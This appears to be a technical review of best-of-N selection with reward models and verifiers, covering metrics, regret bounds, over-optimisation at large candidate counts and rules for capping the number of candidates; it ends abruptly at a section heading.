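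Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, selected from 128 solutions by repeatedly splitting them into random groups of four and having the model rate the solutions in each group together. On mathematics and puzzles, this beat the better of two alternatives, rating each solution separately and the V1 method, by 2 to 7 percentage points. On code, all three methods were similarly accurate. The new method's accuracy still averaged 14.3 points below that of perfect selection from the same solutions.

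Averaging more ratings did not close that gap. Buvanesh and colleagues split the probability p that a wrong solution outscores a right one into p², which they call squared bias, and p(1 − p), the variance. Averaging reduces the variance by making the order of a pair more consistent, but it does not help with pairs that the model consistently puts in the wrong order. The researchers estimate that bias accounts for 91 to 99 percent of the remaining ranking error as the number of ratings grows.

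Removing ties does not necessarily add information, because a judge that always names a winner may be guessing. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found many questions on which a judge gave two responses nearly equal ratings when scoring them separately, but often changed its choice between them when the researchers repeated the comparison. A low tie rate is therefore useful only if the recovery rate is also high.

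### When responses to different prompts compete

The between-prompt part of a score doesn't affect best-of-N selection, but it does affect which responses a filter keeps when it takes the top 30 percent of a pooled dataset. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski designed the Poolwise protocol to test this kind of filtering. The researcher fixes the number of responses to keep, takes the highest-scoring ones from the whole pool, and averages their labels. The researcher must break ties without using the labels, and reports within-prompt accuracy separately. To estimate uncertainty, the researcher resamples the prompts and repeats the whole selection each time.

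The main pool had 378 HelpSteer prompts with four responses each. Random selection would give an average helpfulness of 2.83 on a scale from 0 to 4, and the best possible selection according to the labels would give 3.73. The six reward models' selections averaged 3.20 to 3.33.

When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted each prompt's average score from the scores of its responses, no best-of-4 choice changed, but the average rating of the selected set fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Skywork-Reward-V2 lost the most. Half of its selected responses changed, and the new ones had an average rating of 2.65, compared with 3.31 for the ones they replaced. This lowered the average for the whole set by 0.33 points, about three quarters of the model's original gain over random selection.

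The same adjustment also caused a drop of 6 to 11 percentage points in the share of selected responses that passed automatic checks for following instructions. On a set of news summaries, five of the six models did worse and one did very slightly better.

Subtracting averages changes a finished model's scores. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained new reward models to see whether learning the prompt averages helps. For the responses to one prompt, the average squared error between scores and ratings splits into a within-prompt error and the squared gap between the average score and the average rating. One version of the training used both terms with the correct averages. Another shuffled the average ratings between prompts, and a third left the average term out. The versions otherwise shared the same base model, data and settings, with five training runs each. These are the results for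 the 1.7-billion-parameter models on 1,123 new prompts:

| Training | Within-prompt accuracy | Average rating of the selected set |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt averages | 0.753 | 3.345 |
| Shuffled prompt averages | 0.747 | 3.234 |
| No prompt averages | 0.761 | 3.226 |

The model trained without averages was the most accurate within prompts but selected the lowest-rated set. Among the smaller models, the one trained without averages was also the most accurate within prompts, but its selected set was rated 0.095 points lower than that of the model trained with correct averages. At both sizes, the model trained with correct averages made a better selection in every matched pair of runs.

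Within-prompt accuracy matters less here because the reward models lost most of their potential gain by dividing the places poorly among prompts. For the six original models, a better division would have raised the average rating by 0.36 to 0.48 points without changing the order of any prompt's responses. Perfect ordering within prompts would then have added only about 0.04 to 0.06 points.

A developer filtering training data may not want the highest average rating. Keeping the highest-rated responses favours prompts that existing models already answer well, and a training set may need more of the difficult ones. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fine-tuned models on data filtered with the original scores and with the adjusted scores. Two AI judges had no clear preference between the results, so the adjustment has not been shown to improve the finished model. That doesn't show that the two filters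 are equally good, because the judges often changed their choice when the order of the responses was swapped.

### Matching the metric to the decision

A metric should cover the same comparisons as the decision. For best-of-N, that means computing recovery or accuracy within each prompt before combining prompts. For a pooled filter, it means measuring the quality of the set the filter keeps. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose among nine scorers by that quality instead of within-prompt accuracy, the filtered set's rating on new prompts was 0.04 points higher. When two language models are compared by their average scores on the same prompts, any constant added to all the scores for a prompt cancels out, and Landesberg considers overall agreement a suitable metric.

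The test candidates also need to be as hard to tell apart as the ones the scorer will rank in practice. Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt's four candidates. The pooled correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and the recovery rate from 21.0 to 67.2 percent, although the judge was no better at choosing among the original four.

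## What does a small average error, or a small pairwise error, guarantee about the selection?

Small errors limit how much worse the selected candidate can be than the best one, but they do not guarantee that the best one is selected. The limit is tight if the errors are small on every candidate, and much looser if they are small only on average.

### When every score is close to the truth

Suppose no score is more than e away from the true quality. Let b be the best candidate and a the one with the highest score. Regret is q(b) − q(a), and adding and subtracting the two scores splits it into three parts:

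q(b) − q(a) = [q(b) − s(b)] + [s(b) − s(a)] + [s(a) − q(a)]

The middle part is zero or negative, because a has the highest score. Each of the other parts is at most e, so regret is at most 2e. Regret comes close to this limit when the scorer underrates the best candidate and overrates a worse one. If a response worth 0.60 gets a score of 0.50 and one worth 0.41 gets 0.51, both errors are 0.1 and the regret is 0.19.

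In the earlier example with four responses, scorer A's largest error was 0.22, so its regret could not exceed 0.44, and it was actually 0.2. Scorer B, whose scores were ten times too high, had an error of 8.1 on one response but no regret. The limit is still useful for scorer B, because we can first rescale the scores in whatever way brings them closest to the truth, as long as their order stays the same. Dividing scorer B's scores by ten removes all the error, which lowers the limit on its regret to zero.

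### When only the average error is small

Developers rarely know a scorer's largest error, because a language model can produce far more responses than anyone can check. They can estimate the scorer's mean squared error (MSE) from a sample of the model's responses, but a low MSE still allows large errors on rare responses. Best-of-N will select a rare response if the scorer overrates it enough.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a limit on how much best-of-N can favour such responses. It can only return a response that is among the N samples. If the language model produces a certain response with probability p on each try, the chance that it turns up at least once in N tries is at most N × p. Best-of-N therefore raises the probability of any response at most N-fold, and the mean squared error on the selected response is at most N times the ordinary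 MSE. An average absolute error is never larger than the root of the average squared error, a case of the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, so

average error on the selected response ≤ √(N × MSE)

The same limit holds for the best of the N samples, since picking the best is just another way of choosing one response out of N. These two errors take the place of the two e's in the earlier argument:

average regret ≤ 2√(N × MSE)

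With a root mean squared error of 0.01 (an MSE of 0.0001) and 100 candidates, the MSE times the number of candidates is 0.01, its square root is 0.1, and the limit on regret is twice that, or 0.2. If quality runs from 0 to 1, a scorer that is typically off by one hundredth could still lose a fifth of the range. (Because the two errors fall on different responses, the limit can be tightened to 0.14.) With 2,500 candidates the limit reaches 1 and guarantees nothing. For a verifier with a Brier score of 0.1, the limit already exceeds 1 with three candidates.

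When applying the limit, a team can subtract the scorer's average error on each prompt before computing the MSE, because adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change the selection. The team must also measure the error on responses from the language model it will use. A different model may often produce responses that were rare in the test, and the N-fold argument then no longer holds.

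### Rare responses with inflated scores

The growth with √N is not just a weakness of the proof. Huang and colleagues construct an example with three kinds of response in which best-of-N really does lose an amount proportional to √(N × MSE). For a root error of 0.01 and 100 candidates, one version of it looks like this:

| Response | Share of samples | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useless | 89.5% | 0 | 0 |
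| Good | 10% | 1 | 0.978 |
| Flawed | 0.5% | 0.9 | 1 |

A pool of 100 candidates contains a flawed response 39 percent of the time. Whenever it does, the scorer picks the flawed response, which gives a regret of 0.1, so the average regret is about 0.04. For a pool of 1,000, we make the flawed response ten times rarer and its error about three times larger. The MSE stays the same, but the average regret rises to about 0.12.

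The example has to change with N to produce this growth. With the scorer in the table, regret levels off at 0.1 however many candidates the program draws. The √N limit describes the worst scorer for each N, and the regret of any one scorer may grow more slowly or not at all.

### Whether the pool contains a good response

Since regret is also zero when every candidate is equally bad, a guarantee of good output requires the language model to produce good responses often enough, a property that researchers call coverage. Huang and colleagues measure it against a target, which is some better way of responding that the selection is meant to match:

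C = average, over responses from the target, of (probability under the target / probability under the language model)

A lower C means better coverage. If the language model answers correctly with probability p and the target is the same model restricted to its correct answers, C is 1/p. In the table, a target that always gives the good response has a C of 10.

For quality between 0 and 1, and leaving out constant factors, their limit on how far best-of-N falls short of the target is

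C × log(1/root error) / N + √(N × MSE)

As the number of candidates grows, the first term shrinks because a good candidate is more likely to appear, while the second grows because an overrated one is more likely to be picked. The table shows both effects. Best-of-10 averages only 0.67 in quality, mainly because a third of the pools contain only useless responses. Best-of-50 averages 0.97, but best-of-1,000 falls back to 0.90 because almost every pool of that size contains a flawed response.

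With the best choice of N, the limit shrinks in proportion to the root error raised to the power 2/3, so cutting the root error to an eighth cuts the limit only to a quarter. Another selection method could in principle do better. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall below ¼√(C × MSE), but this lower bound shrinks in direct proportion to the root error. They also show that best-of-N cannot match the lower bound in general. For every N, there is a case with good coverage, containing a long series of ever better and ever rarer responses, in which the shortfall is on the scale of the larger limit. Since the difficult case can differ from one N to the next, no choice of N based only on coverage and MSE can guarantee a shortfall near the lower bound, but a particular language model and scorer may still have a good N.

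The gap disappears under a stricter condition that limits the largest ratio of the target's probability to the language model's, rather than the average ratio. Right-or-wrong tasks meet this condition when p is not too small, because the ratio is 1/p for every correct answer. So for mathematics with checkable answers, best-of-N with a well-chosen N has a guarantee close to the best possible.

Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, give exact results for right-or-wrong tasks when the verifier only accepts or rejects. Suppose a program keeps sampling until the verifier accepts an answer. The chance that the final answer is wrong is

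(1 − p) × (1 − pJ/v)

where v is the share of all answers that the verifier accepts, and J is the share of correct answers it accepts minus the share of wrong ones. Take a language model that is right 20 percent of the time and a verifier that accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 10 percent of wrong ones. Then v is 0.26 and J is 0.8, and the final answer is right 69 percent of the time, after about four samples on average. This verifier has an MSE of 0.1, for which the general limit guaranteed nothing with three candidates. Knowing which kinds of mistake a verifier makes, and how often, can therefore give a useful prediction where the MSE alone cannot.

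### A more cautious way to select

Huang and colleagues propose a replacement for best-of-N called InferenceTimePessimism. It returns high-scoring responses more often than low-scoring ones, but it limits how much a high score can raise a response's probability. Each response gets the weight

w = max(0, (s − λ)/β)

The developer chooses β, which sets how cautious the selection is, and the program finds the λ that makes the average weight 1. The program then goes through the samples one at a time, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts.

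Suppose four equally likely responses have scores of 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and β is 0.1. Then λ is 0.4 and the weights are 3, 0, 1 and 0, so the program returns the first response three times out of four and the third one time out of four. With a β of 0.05, it always returns the first. For any fixed β, the weights have an upper limit that doesn't depend on N, so drawing more samples doesn't keep making a rare, overrated response more likely to win. With the right β, the method's guarantee matches the floor of √(C × MSE) up to a constant factor.

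This method depends on the scores' values as well as their order. Doubling all four scores has the same effect as halving β, so the developer needs scores on a stable scale. The best β also depends on C and the MSE, which the developer may not know.

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on mathematics and chemistry questions, allowing up to 8,192 candidates. When Mistral-7B generated the answers and the smallest reward model scored them, best-of-N was 20 percent less accurate on the MATH problems than Mistral-7B's ordinary responses, and the cautious method was 10 percent more accurate. With the largest reward model, on easier school problems, best-of-N improved accuracy by 64 percent and the cautious method by 53 percent. The comparison favoured the cautious method because the researchers chose its best β but fixed N at 8,192. They report that best-of-N does about as well as the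 cautious method once N is tuned.

That is what the theory predicts for right-or-wrong questions, so these tests could not show the advantage it predicts for the cautious method elsewhere. A small trial on open-ended prompts was too noisy to distinguish the two methods. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) argues that the analysis also leaves out the shape of the score distribution, which it says determines when caution helps.

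### Pairwise error and win rate

Sriraman and Block start from a different measure of the scorer, its pairwise error. They draw two random responses from the language model to the same prompt and compare how the scores and the true qualities rank them. A pair counts as 0 if the rankings agree, 1 if they are reversed, and ½ if only the scores or only the true qualities tie. If the true qualities never tie, the pairwise error equals 1 minus the pairwise accuracy, with tied scores counted as half correct.

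Neither pairwise error nor MSE limits the other. Scorer B has a large MSE but a pairwise error of zero, and increasing its multiplier can make the MSE arbitrarily large. Sriraman and Block use a scorer that adds or subtracts a small amount at random for the opposite case. Suppose one response in ten has a quality of 1, the rest lie between 0 and 0.005, and the random amount is 0.01. The root-mean-square error is only 0.01, but the scorer gets at least 20 percent of pairs wrong because it often misorders the nearly equal responses. Best-of-N still picks a response of quality 1 whenever the pool contains one, and otherwise loses at most 0.005.

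Pairwise error does limit the loss of win rate, the chance that the selected response beats a fresh one from the same language model. The proof uses the same N-fold argument. Since best-of-N raises the probability of any response at most N-fold, the scorer misjudges the selected response's comparisons with fresh responses at most N times as often as it misjudges ordinary pairs. Without tied scores, the selected response would beat a fresh one with probability N/(N + 1) if the scorer were the judge, because the fresh response is equally likely to hold any place among the N + 1. The true win rate is therefore at least

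N/(N + 1) − N × pairwise error

With a pairwise error of 0.01, this guarantee is best at N = 9, where it gives a win rate of 81 percent. Raising N to 100 makes it worthless. If the pairwise error is above about 0.083, no N gives a guarantee above 50 percent, the win rate of a random response. The reward models trained for the Poolwise experiments had a within-prompt accuracy of about 75 percent, which is a pairwise error of about 0.25, although some of their apparent mistakes may have been errors in the human ratings. Selection may still work when the guarantee is worthless, but a team has to measure how well the scorer selects.

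Like Huang and colleagues, Sriraman and Block compare best-of-N with a target, but they measure the shortfall in win rate. The shortfall again has one term for coverage and one for the scorer's mistakes. The second term is here proportional to N times the pairwise error, up to a logarithmic factor. They also prove that no selection method can guarantee a much smaller shortfall, so best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal for win rate up to that factor. The cautious method of Huang and colleagues has no such guarantee, and its shortfall in win rate can be arbitrarily many times that of a simpler method.

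The simpler method, a variant of best-of-N, protects against too large an N by keeping the top 1/M of the samples by score and returning one of them at random. In the table above, the top tenth of a large sample has one flawed response for every 19 good ones. A random choice from that tenth has an average quality of 0.995, compared with 0.90 for best-of-1,000, and drawing more samples does no harm. Unlike InferenceTimePessimism, this method uses only the order of the scores. The developer still has to choose M. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the usual choice where a falling win rate at large N is not a concern.

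### Expected quality or win rate as the goal

A small pairwise error does not limit the loss of expected quality. Suppose one response in a thousand is worth 100 and the others are worth between 0 and 1. A scorer ranks the ordinary responses perfectly but puts the exceptional one last. Its pairwise error is only 0.002, and best-of-1,000 has a win rate of 99.8 percent, compared with 99.9 percent for a perfect scorer. But its selections are worth only about 1 on average, while the perfect scorer's are worth about 64.

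Sriraman and Block prove a stronger version, in which every selection method can lose an arbitrarily large amount of expected quality even when the pairwise error is tiny. Their proof needs true quality to have no upper limit. If quality lies between 0 and 1, regret is at most 1, and it can be above zero only when the scorer misorders some pair in the pool. Without tied scores, the average regret is then at most the pairwise error times the number of pairs, N(N − 1)/2. This guarantee is still weak, because a pool of 100 candidates has 4,950 pairs.

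The two papers' conclusions about best-of-N therefore differ but don't contradict each other. Adam Block is an author of both, and the later paper attributes the difference to the earlier one's assumptions. The goals differ when some answers are much better than others, but they coincide on right-or-wrong tasks, because every 10-point gain in accuracy raises the win rate by 5 points.

The argument for win rate is that developers usually get their data from annotators who compare responses, and evaluations of chat models often report win rates too. Comparisons give little information about the size of large differences in quality. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 10 between two scores means that annotators prefer the better response 99.995 percent of the time, and a gap of 11 means 99.998 percent. It would take a huge number of comparisons to tell these rates apart. Sriraman and Block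 go further and doubt whether a true numerical reward exists. They also object that rescaling the scores changes the MSE, but this is easier to answer, since for best-of-N we can use the rescaling that makes the MSE smallest.

Sometimes, though, quality has a numerical measure that doesn't depend on anyone's comparisons. A faulty software fix may waste an hour of work or a week, and one program may run twice as fast as another or a hundred times as fast. Win rate counts a narrow loss the same as a disastrous one, so a selection method could win most comparisons and still do harm on average. Huang and colleagues aim to maximise expected quality, which accounts for the size of each loss, although they acknowledge that MSE may not be the tightest measure of a scorer's error for that purpose.

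Win rate is the more defensible goal for choosing among poems, but expected quality is more defensible for choosing among software fixes, provided the team can put a believable number on the harm from each failure.

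## How does the number of candidates change what the scorer must get right?

Guarantees based on a scorer's average error weaken as the number of candidates, N, grows, because best-of-N then favours the very highest scores more strongly. An exact formula for the quality of the selected response shows which part of the ranking matters at each N.

### Quality along the ranking

Give each response a quantile u, the share of the language model's responses to the same prompt that score lower. A response at u = 0.9 outscores 90 percent of the others. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of the responses at quantile u. If scores never tie, the average quality of the selected response is

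V(N) = ∫ Q(u) × N × u^(N−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1

A sampled response at quantile u wins if the other N − 1 samples all score lower, which happens with probability u^(N−1). Any of the N samples could be the winner, so the winner's quantile has density N·u^(N−1). *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derived this analysis of best-of-N, and Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) use it in *Whether or Where?* to work out when a larger pool does harm.

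Suppose Q equals 0.4 below the median, 0.8 between the median and the 99th percentile, and 0.2 above the 99th percentile. The integral is then 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.99^N − 0.4 × 0.5^N.

| N | Selected from the bottom half | Selected from the median to the 99th percentile | Selected from the top 1% | V(N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0.59 |
| 8 | 0.4% | 91.9% | 7.7% | 0.75 |
| 64 | 0% | 52.6% | 47.4% | 0.52 |
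| 256 | 0% | 7.6% | 92.4% | 0.25 |

Quality peaks at 0.76 when N = 6. From N = 42 onwards, best-of-N does worse than picking a response at random.

This flaw has little effect on ranking metrics. If Q is the chance that an answer is correct, the scorer's AUC is 0.70. Raising Q in the top 1 percent from 0.2 to 0.8 would increase the AUC only to 0.71, but it would increase V(64) from 0.52 to 0.80.

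Gui and colleagues also derive the effect of adding one candidate. A new candidate changes the selection only if it outscores the current best, and average quality then changes by the difference in Q between their two positions. When the number of candidates rises from N to N + 1, changes in Q matter most near quantile N/(N + 1), which is the 89th percentile for the ninth candidate and the 98th for the 65th.

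V can therefore fall only if Q falls somewhere. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V also has a single peak, so a developer can stop at the first N where adding another candidate doesn't raise V.

Small pools reveal little about the very top of the ranking. A flaw in how the scorer treats the top 0.01 percent of candidates by score can change the average result of best-of-100 by at most 1 percent of the range of quality, but it almost completely determines the result of best-of-100,000. So no test on a finite pool can rule out a decline in quality at larger N.

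### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation means selecting so hard on the score that true quality falls while the score keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences, then used the smaller models to select responses and the gold model to score those selections.

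As N grew, the gold score first rose and later fell. It followed the formula

R = d(α − βd), where d² = log N − (N − 1)/N

Here d² is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far selection has moved the distribution of responses from the language model's own. The constant α sets the initial gain, and β sets how fast the gain declines. Both changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. The researchers chose the formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

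The score peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, it peaks at about 150 candidates, and the gain doesn't fall to zero until about 24 million. The decline is slow because d² grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, N.

More training data raised the gold scores and reduced over-optimisation, but Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. The gain in quality is roughly proportional to

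√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of training comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. The idea behind log M is that M comparisons can give information about at most 2M responses, and the best of 2M draws from a Gaussian distribution improves only with √log M. The researchers tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and it explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the results. If it holds, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the largest achievable gain by only about a quarter. The rule describes a gain that levels off, however, and it doesn't predict how far quality falls if N keeps growing.

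In both experiments the reference label is another model's score, so human labels might have given different results.

Gao and colleagues also noticed that over-optimisation can't be explained by the simplest model, in which a score is true quality plus an independent error and both are Gaussian. If the two have equal variance, a response that scores 2 points above average is on average 1 point better. A higher score always means higher expected quality in this model, so larger pools raise expected quality by less than they raise the score, but never lower it. The decline in quality must therefore come from some other property of the errors.

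### Which errors make large pools harmful

Gui and colleagues show that the effect of adding candidates depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. For example, half of the answers to a task might be right, with a true quality of 1, and half wrong, with a quality of 0. If the score is the quality plus an independent error, a wrong answer needs an error of 10 to score 10, while a right answer needs an error of 9.

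- With Gaussian errors, the larger error becomes ever less likely relative to the smaller one as the score rises. The highest-scoring answers are almost all right, and accuracy approaches 100 percent, though very slowly.
- Laplace errors become rarer by a constant factor with each extra unit. If that factor is 2.7, the highest-scoring answers are right 73 percent of the time, and accuracy levels off there.
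- With heavy-tailed errors, an error of 10 is nearly as likely as one of 9, and the two become more alike further out. An extreme score then says almost nothing about quality, and accuracy returns to 50 percent.

Student-t distributions are heavy-tailed, and extreme errors become rarer as their parameter ν increases. In this example, the best N is 5 for ν = 1, 11 for ν = 3 and 22 to 24 for ν = 5. Tripling the size of the errors hardly changes the best N.

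In simulations with up to 512 candidates, a higher correlation between scores and quality made the decline in the selected candidate's quality start later and reduced its size, but did not prevent it. With ν = 2.5 and a correlation of 0.5, quality peaked at N = 12 and had fallen by 0.50 at N = 512, on a scale from −1.73 to 1.73. With a correlation of 0.95, it peaked at N = 32 and had fallen by 0.30 at N = 512.

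Gaussian errors can also do harm if they are larger for bad responses than for good ones. Extreme scores then come mostly from bad responses, and best-of-N can do worse than a random choice. In one simulation of this kind, quality fell substantially at large N even though the scorer put 83 percent of pairs in the right order.

### The ROC curve for right-or-wrong answers

When answers are either right or wrong, a verifier's ROC curve contains everything about the verifier that best-of-N depends on. To draw the curve, a researcher tries every possible score threshold. At each one, F is the share of wrong answers that score above it and T(F) is the share of right answers that do. The area under the curve is the AUC. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that for one question, with a language model that is right with probability p, the accuracy of best-of-N is

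1 − (1 − p) × N × ∫ [(1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F))]^(N−1) dF

The expression in square brackets is the share of all answers that score below the threshold, and it corresponds to u in the quantile formula. The term after the first minus sign is the probability that a wrong answer wins.

At N = 2 the formula reduces to p² + 2p(1 − p) × AUC, so for a given p the AUC alone determines the result. The earlier example has a p of 0.594 and an AUC of 0.695, which gives 0.69. As N grows, the lower left corner of the curve matters more and more, because only the strictest thresholds still affect the result. If the curve starts at the origin with slope m, accuracy approaches

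m × p / (m × p + 1 − p)

The slope compares how common right and wrong answers are at the very highest scores. In the example, the top 1 percent of the ranking is mostly wrong, so the slope is only 0.17 and accuracy approaches 20 percent as the number of candidates grows. If a language model is right 20 percent of the time, the slope must be 76 for accuracy to approach 95 percent.

If the curve's slope never increases from left to right, accuracy never falls as N grows. Over-optimisation therefore requires a verifier whose answers in some high range of scores are less likely to be correct than those in a lower range.

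Results at small N depend mainly on other parts of the curve, so they predict results at large N poorly. Dorner and colleagues prove that when a verifier's accuracy approaches a limit below 100 percent as N grows, other verifiers can match its results arbitrarily closely up to any chosen N and then approach 0 or 100 percent. If curves whose slope increases are ruled out, accuracy can no longer decline toward 0 percent, but it can still approach 100 percent.

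In tests, Qwen3 and Llama models served as verifiers, rating answers from 0 to 10. On one school mathematics question, several verifiers had almost the same accuracy with up to three candidate answers, but diverged with more. Across a full set of such questions, a 4-billion-parameter and a 32-billion-parameter verifier performed equally well with few candidates, but a gap appeared as the number grew. A team that compared these two verifiers only on small pools would have seen no reason to use the larger one.

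### Sampling until a score is high enough

Dorner and colleagues compare best-of-N with the procedure that Mukherjee and colleagues analysed, in which a program keeps sampling until the verifier accepts an answer. In Dorner and colleagues' comparison, the verifier accepts an answer if its score passes a threshold. They call this rejection sampling, but developers also use that name for fine-tuning on best-of-N winners.

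In the earlier example, with a verifier that judged 90 percent of answers correctly, rejection sampling was 69 percent accurate and used about four samples on average. Best-of-4 with the same verifier and language model was only 49 percent accurate. In 30 percent of its pools, the verifier rejects all four answers, and best-of-4 has to return one of them anyway. Rejection sampling keeps drawing answers in those cases, and it stops sooner when the verifier accepts an early answer.

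If the slope of the verifier's ROC curve never increases, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of samples. Both methods approach the same accuracy as the number of samples grows, so neither can compensate for a verifier that fails at the highest scores. In tests on two full sets of mathematics problems, rejection sampling did better with few samples, but the difference disappeared with more.

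Best-of-N uses an amount of compute that is known in advance, and it can generate all the candidates at once. Unlike a rejection threshold, it also works unchanged when a reward model's scores include an arbitrary constant that differs from prompt to prompt.

### A formula for the turning point

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. They assume that right answers' scores follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μc and standard deviation σc, and wrong answers' scores another with μw and σw. The highest of n Gaussian scores is roughly the mean plus σ√(2 log n). If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers' scores are more spread out, the best right answer usually leads in small pools and the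 best wrong one in large pools. Setting the two expressions equal gives the turning point:

n* = exp( (μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²) )

If the means differ by 1.5 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, n* is 90. Lowering the larger standard deviation to 1.4 raises n* to about 1,100. A small error in estimating a standard deviation can therefore change n* more than tenfold.

Yano and colleagues call n* a leading-order estimate of the crossover, which need not be where accuracy peaks. The formula also omits the share of answers that are right. If that share is one half, evaluating the first example numerically shows accuracy peaking at about 76 percent near N = 11 and falling to about 69 percent at N = 90. The formula helps explain why a turning point exists, but stopping at n* can be much too late.

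### How often larger pools do harm in practice

Gui and colleagues looked for declines in the pools of 32 responses per prompt that Frick and colleagues released. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, for a total of 65 combinations. Their tail statistic is the share of correct answers among the four highest-scoring responses minus the share among all 32. A negative value means the top four are correct less often than a random choice from the 32.

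Six of the 65 values were negative, all on MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems. Only one of these combinations, the one with Eurus-RM-7B, clearly improved at first and then declined. Its accuracy peaked at N = 2 and was 6 percentage points lower at N = 32. With three other reward models, any selection reduced accuracy, and best-of-32 was 8 to 17 points less accurate than a random response. The evidence for the remaining two was weaker.

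The six reward models put only 39 to 54 percent of the programming pairs in the right order, so their errors were not confined to the very top of the rankings, and an ordinary check of ranking accuracy would have exposed these failures too. The wrong programs they ranked highest tended to look polished. They were about 13 percent longer than other wrong programs and more likely to include documentation.

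The result also depended on which language model wrote the programs. The four programs that Eurus-RM-7B ranked highest were 13 points more accurate than average when Llama-3-8B wrote them, and 13 points less accurate than average when Claude 3 Haiku did. A team should therefore repeat the test when it changes the language model, even if it keeps the same scorer.

Gui and colleagues tested four reward models on two sets of mathematics problems, using pools of 256 answers. When the reward models were given both question and answer, accuracy showed no statistically clear decline as the number of candidates, N, grew. One reward model's accuracy peaked at N = 4 and fell 6 points by N = 256 when it was given only the answer. Putting a placeholder for the question in the usual chat format removed the clear decline, so the unusual format of the answer-only input may have contributed more than the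 missing question.

Yano and colleagues had much larger pools, with 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem and a language model. In about 71 percent of cases, right answers had the higher average score but wrong answers had the larger spread. Under the Gaussian model, accuracy eventually declines in such cases as N grows. Yet average accuracy was still rising at N = 8,192 for the four reward models with full tabulated results. With Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, for example, it rose from 32.6 percent at N = 32 to 37.3 percent at N = 8,192. On the problems where over-optimisation occurred, accuracy with the same reward model fell from 15.8 to 3.7 percent.

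Gains on other problems can hide such losses in an average. Many turning points may also lie beyond the largest pool tested, which would explain why Gui and colleagues saw so few declines in pools of 32 and 256. Another possible reason is that the scores are often not Gaussian. Many of the distributions Yano and colleagues report have a long tail of low scores, so some of the extra spread among wrong answers is at the bottom of the ranking, where it cannot affect which answer is selected.

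### Capping the number of candidates

If accuracy declines in large pools, the simplest remedy is to use a smaller N. Gui and colleagues tested a rule for capping N. They split the prompts for each combination into two halves and computed the tail statistic on one half. If it was negative, they capped N at whichever value up to 32 worked best on that half; otherwise they kept it at 32. They then measured accuracy on the other half and repeated the test with the halves swapped.

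Across the 65 combinations, the cap raised accuracy by an average of 0.9 percentage points compared with best-of-32. Almost all of the gain came from the six combinations with negative tail statistics, where it averaged 9.2 points. A softer rule, which picks responses at random but favours high-ranked ones, did about as well.

The researchers also asked which measure best predicts where a cap will help. Of the 130 halves, nine had a cap that clearly improved accuracy on the other half. Here AUC is the chance that a measure ranks one of these nine above one of the others:

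| Measure | AUC |
|---|---|
| Tail statistic | 0.983 |
| Ranking accuracy over all pairs | 0.972 |
| Spread of the highest scores, without labels | 0.355 |

The difference between the first two is well within the statistical uncertainty. So, at least on these pools, the tail statistic gives little extra warning to a team that already measures ranking accuracy within prompts. It does show where in the ranking the problem lies, and so roughly which values of N it affects. The comparison has only nine positive cases, nearly all on programming, so it provides little evidence about scorers that rank well overall but fail at the very top.

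The last row shows why a cap is hard to set without labels, since the same distribution of scores can have right or wrong answers at the top. Yano and colleagues get around this by fitting two overlapping Gaussian distributions to the scores so far and assuming that the higher-scoring group is the right answers. Their program stops sampling once it has at least 32 candidates, the lower-scoring group has the larger spread, and the estimated n* is no larger than the number already drawn.

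With a budget of 8,192 candidates, this saved 21 to 32 percent of the samples for the four reward models and left average accuracy about the same or slightly higher. On the problems where over-optimisation occurred, it recovered only part of the lost accuracy. With Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, it raised accuracy on those problems from 3.7 to 7.9 percent, compared with 15.8 percent at N = 32. The assumption about the two groups also failed in 11 percent of cases, where wrong answers had the higher average score. A team with labelled pools can check the top of the ranking directly, but the pools need to be at least as large as the N it plans to use.

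## Which metrics have predicted selection quality in experiments with reward models?

Labelling pools large enough to test the top of a scorer's ranking is expensive, so teams often choose between reward models by a single cheaper metric. A researcher can test such a metric by computing it for several reward models, measuring the quality of the responses each one selects, and checking whether the two rankings agree. The reward models should all choose among responses from the same language model, because the gain from selection also depends on the pool. In *Predicting Inference-Time Scaling Gains from Labeled Validation-Set Output Statistics*, Zhang and Li (2026) used four statistics of language models' sampled answers and those answers' correctness to predict how much best-of-N would help each model. The predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with the measured gains.

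### Ten reward models with flipped labels

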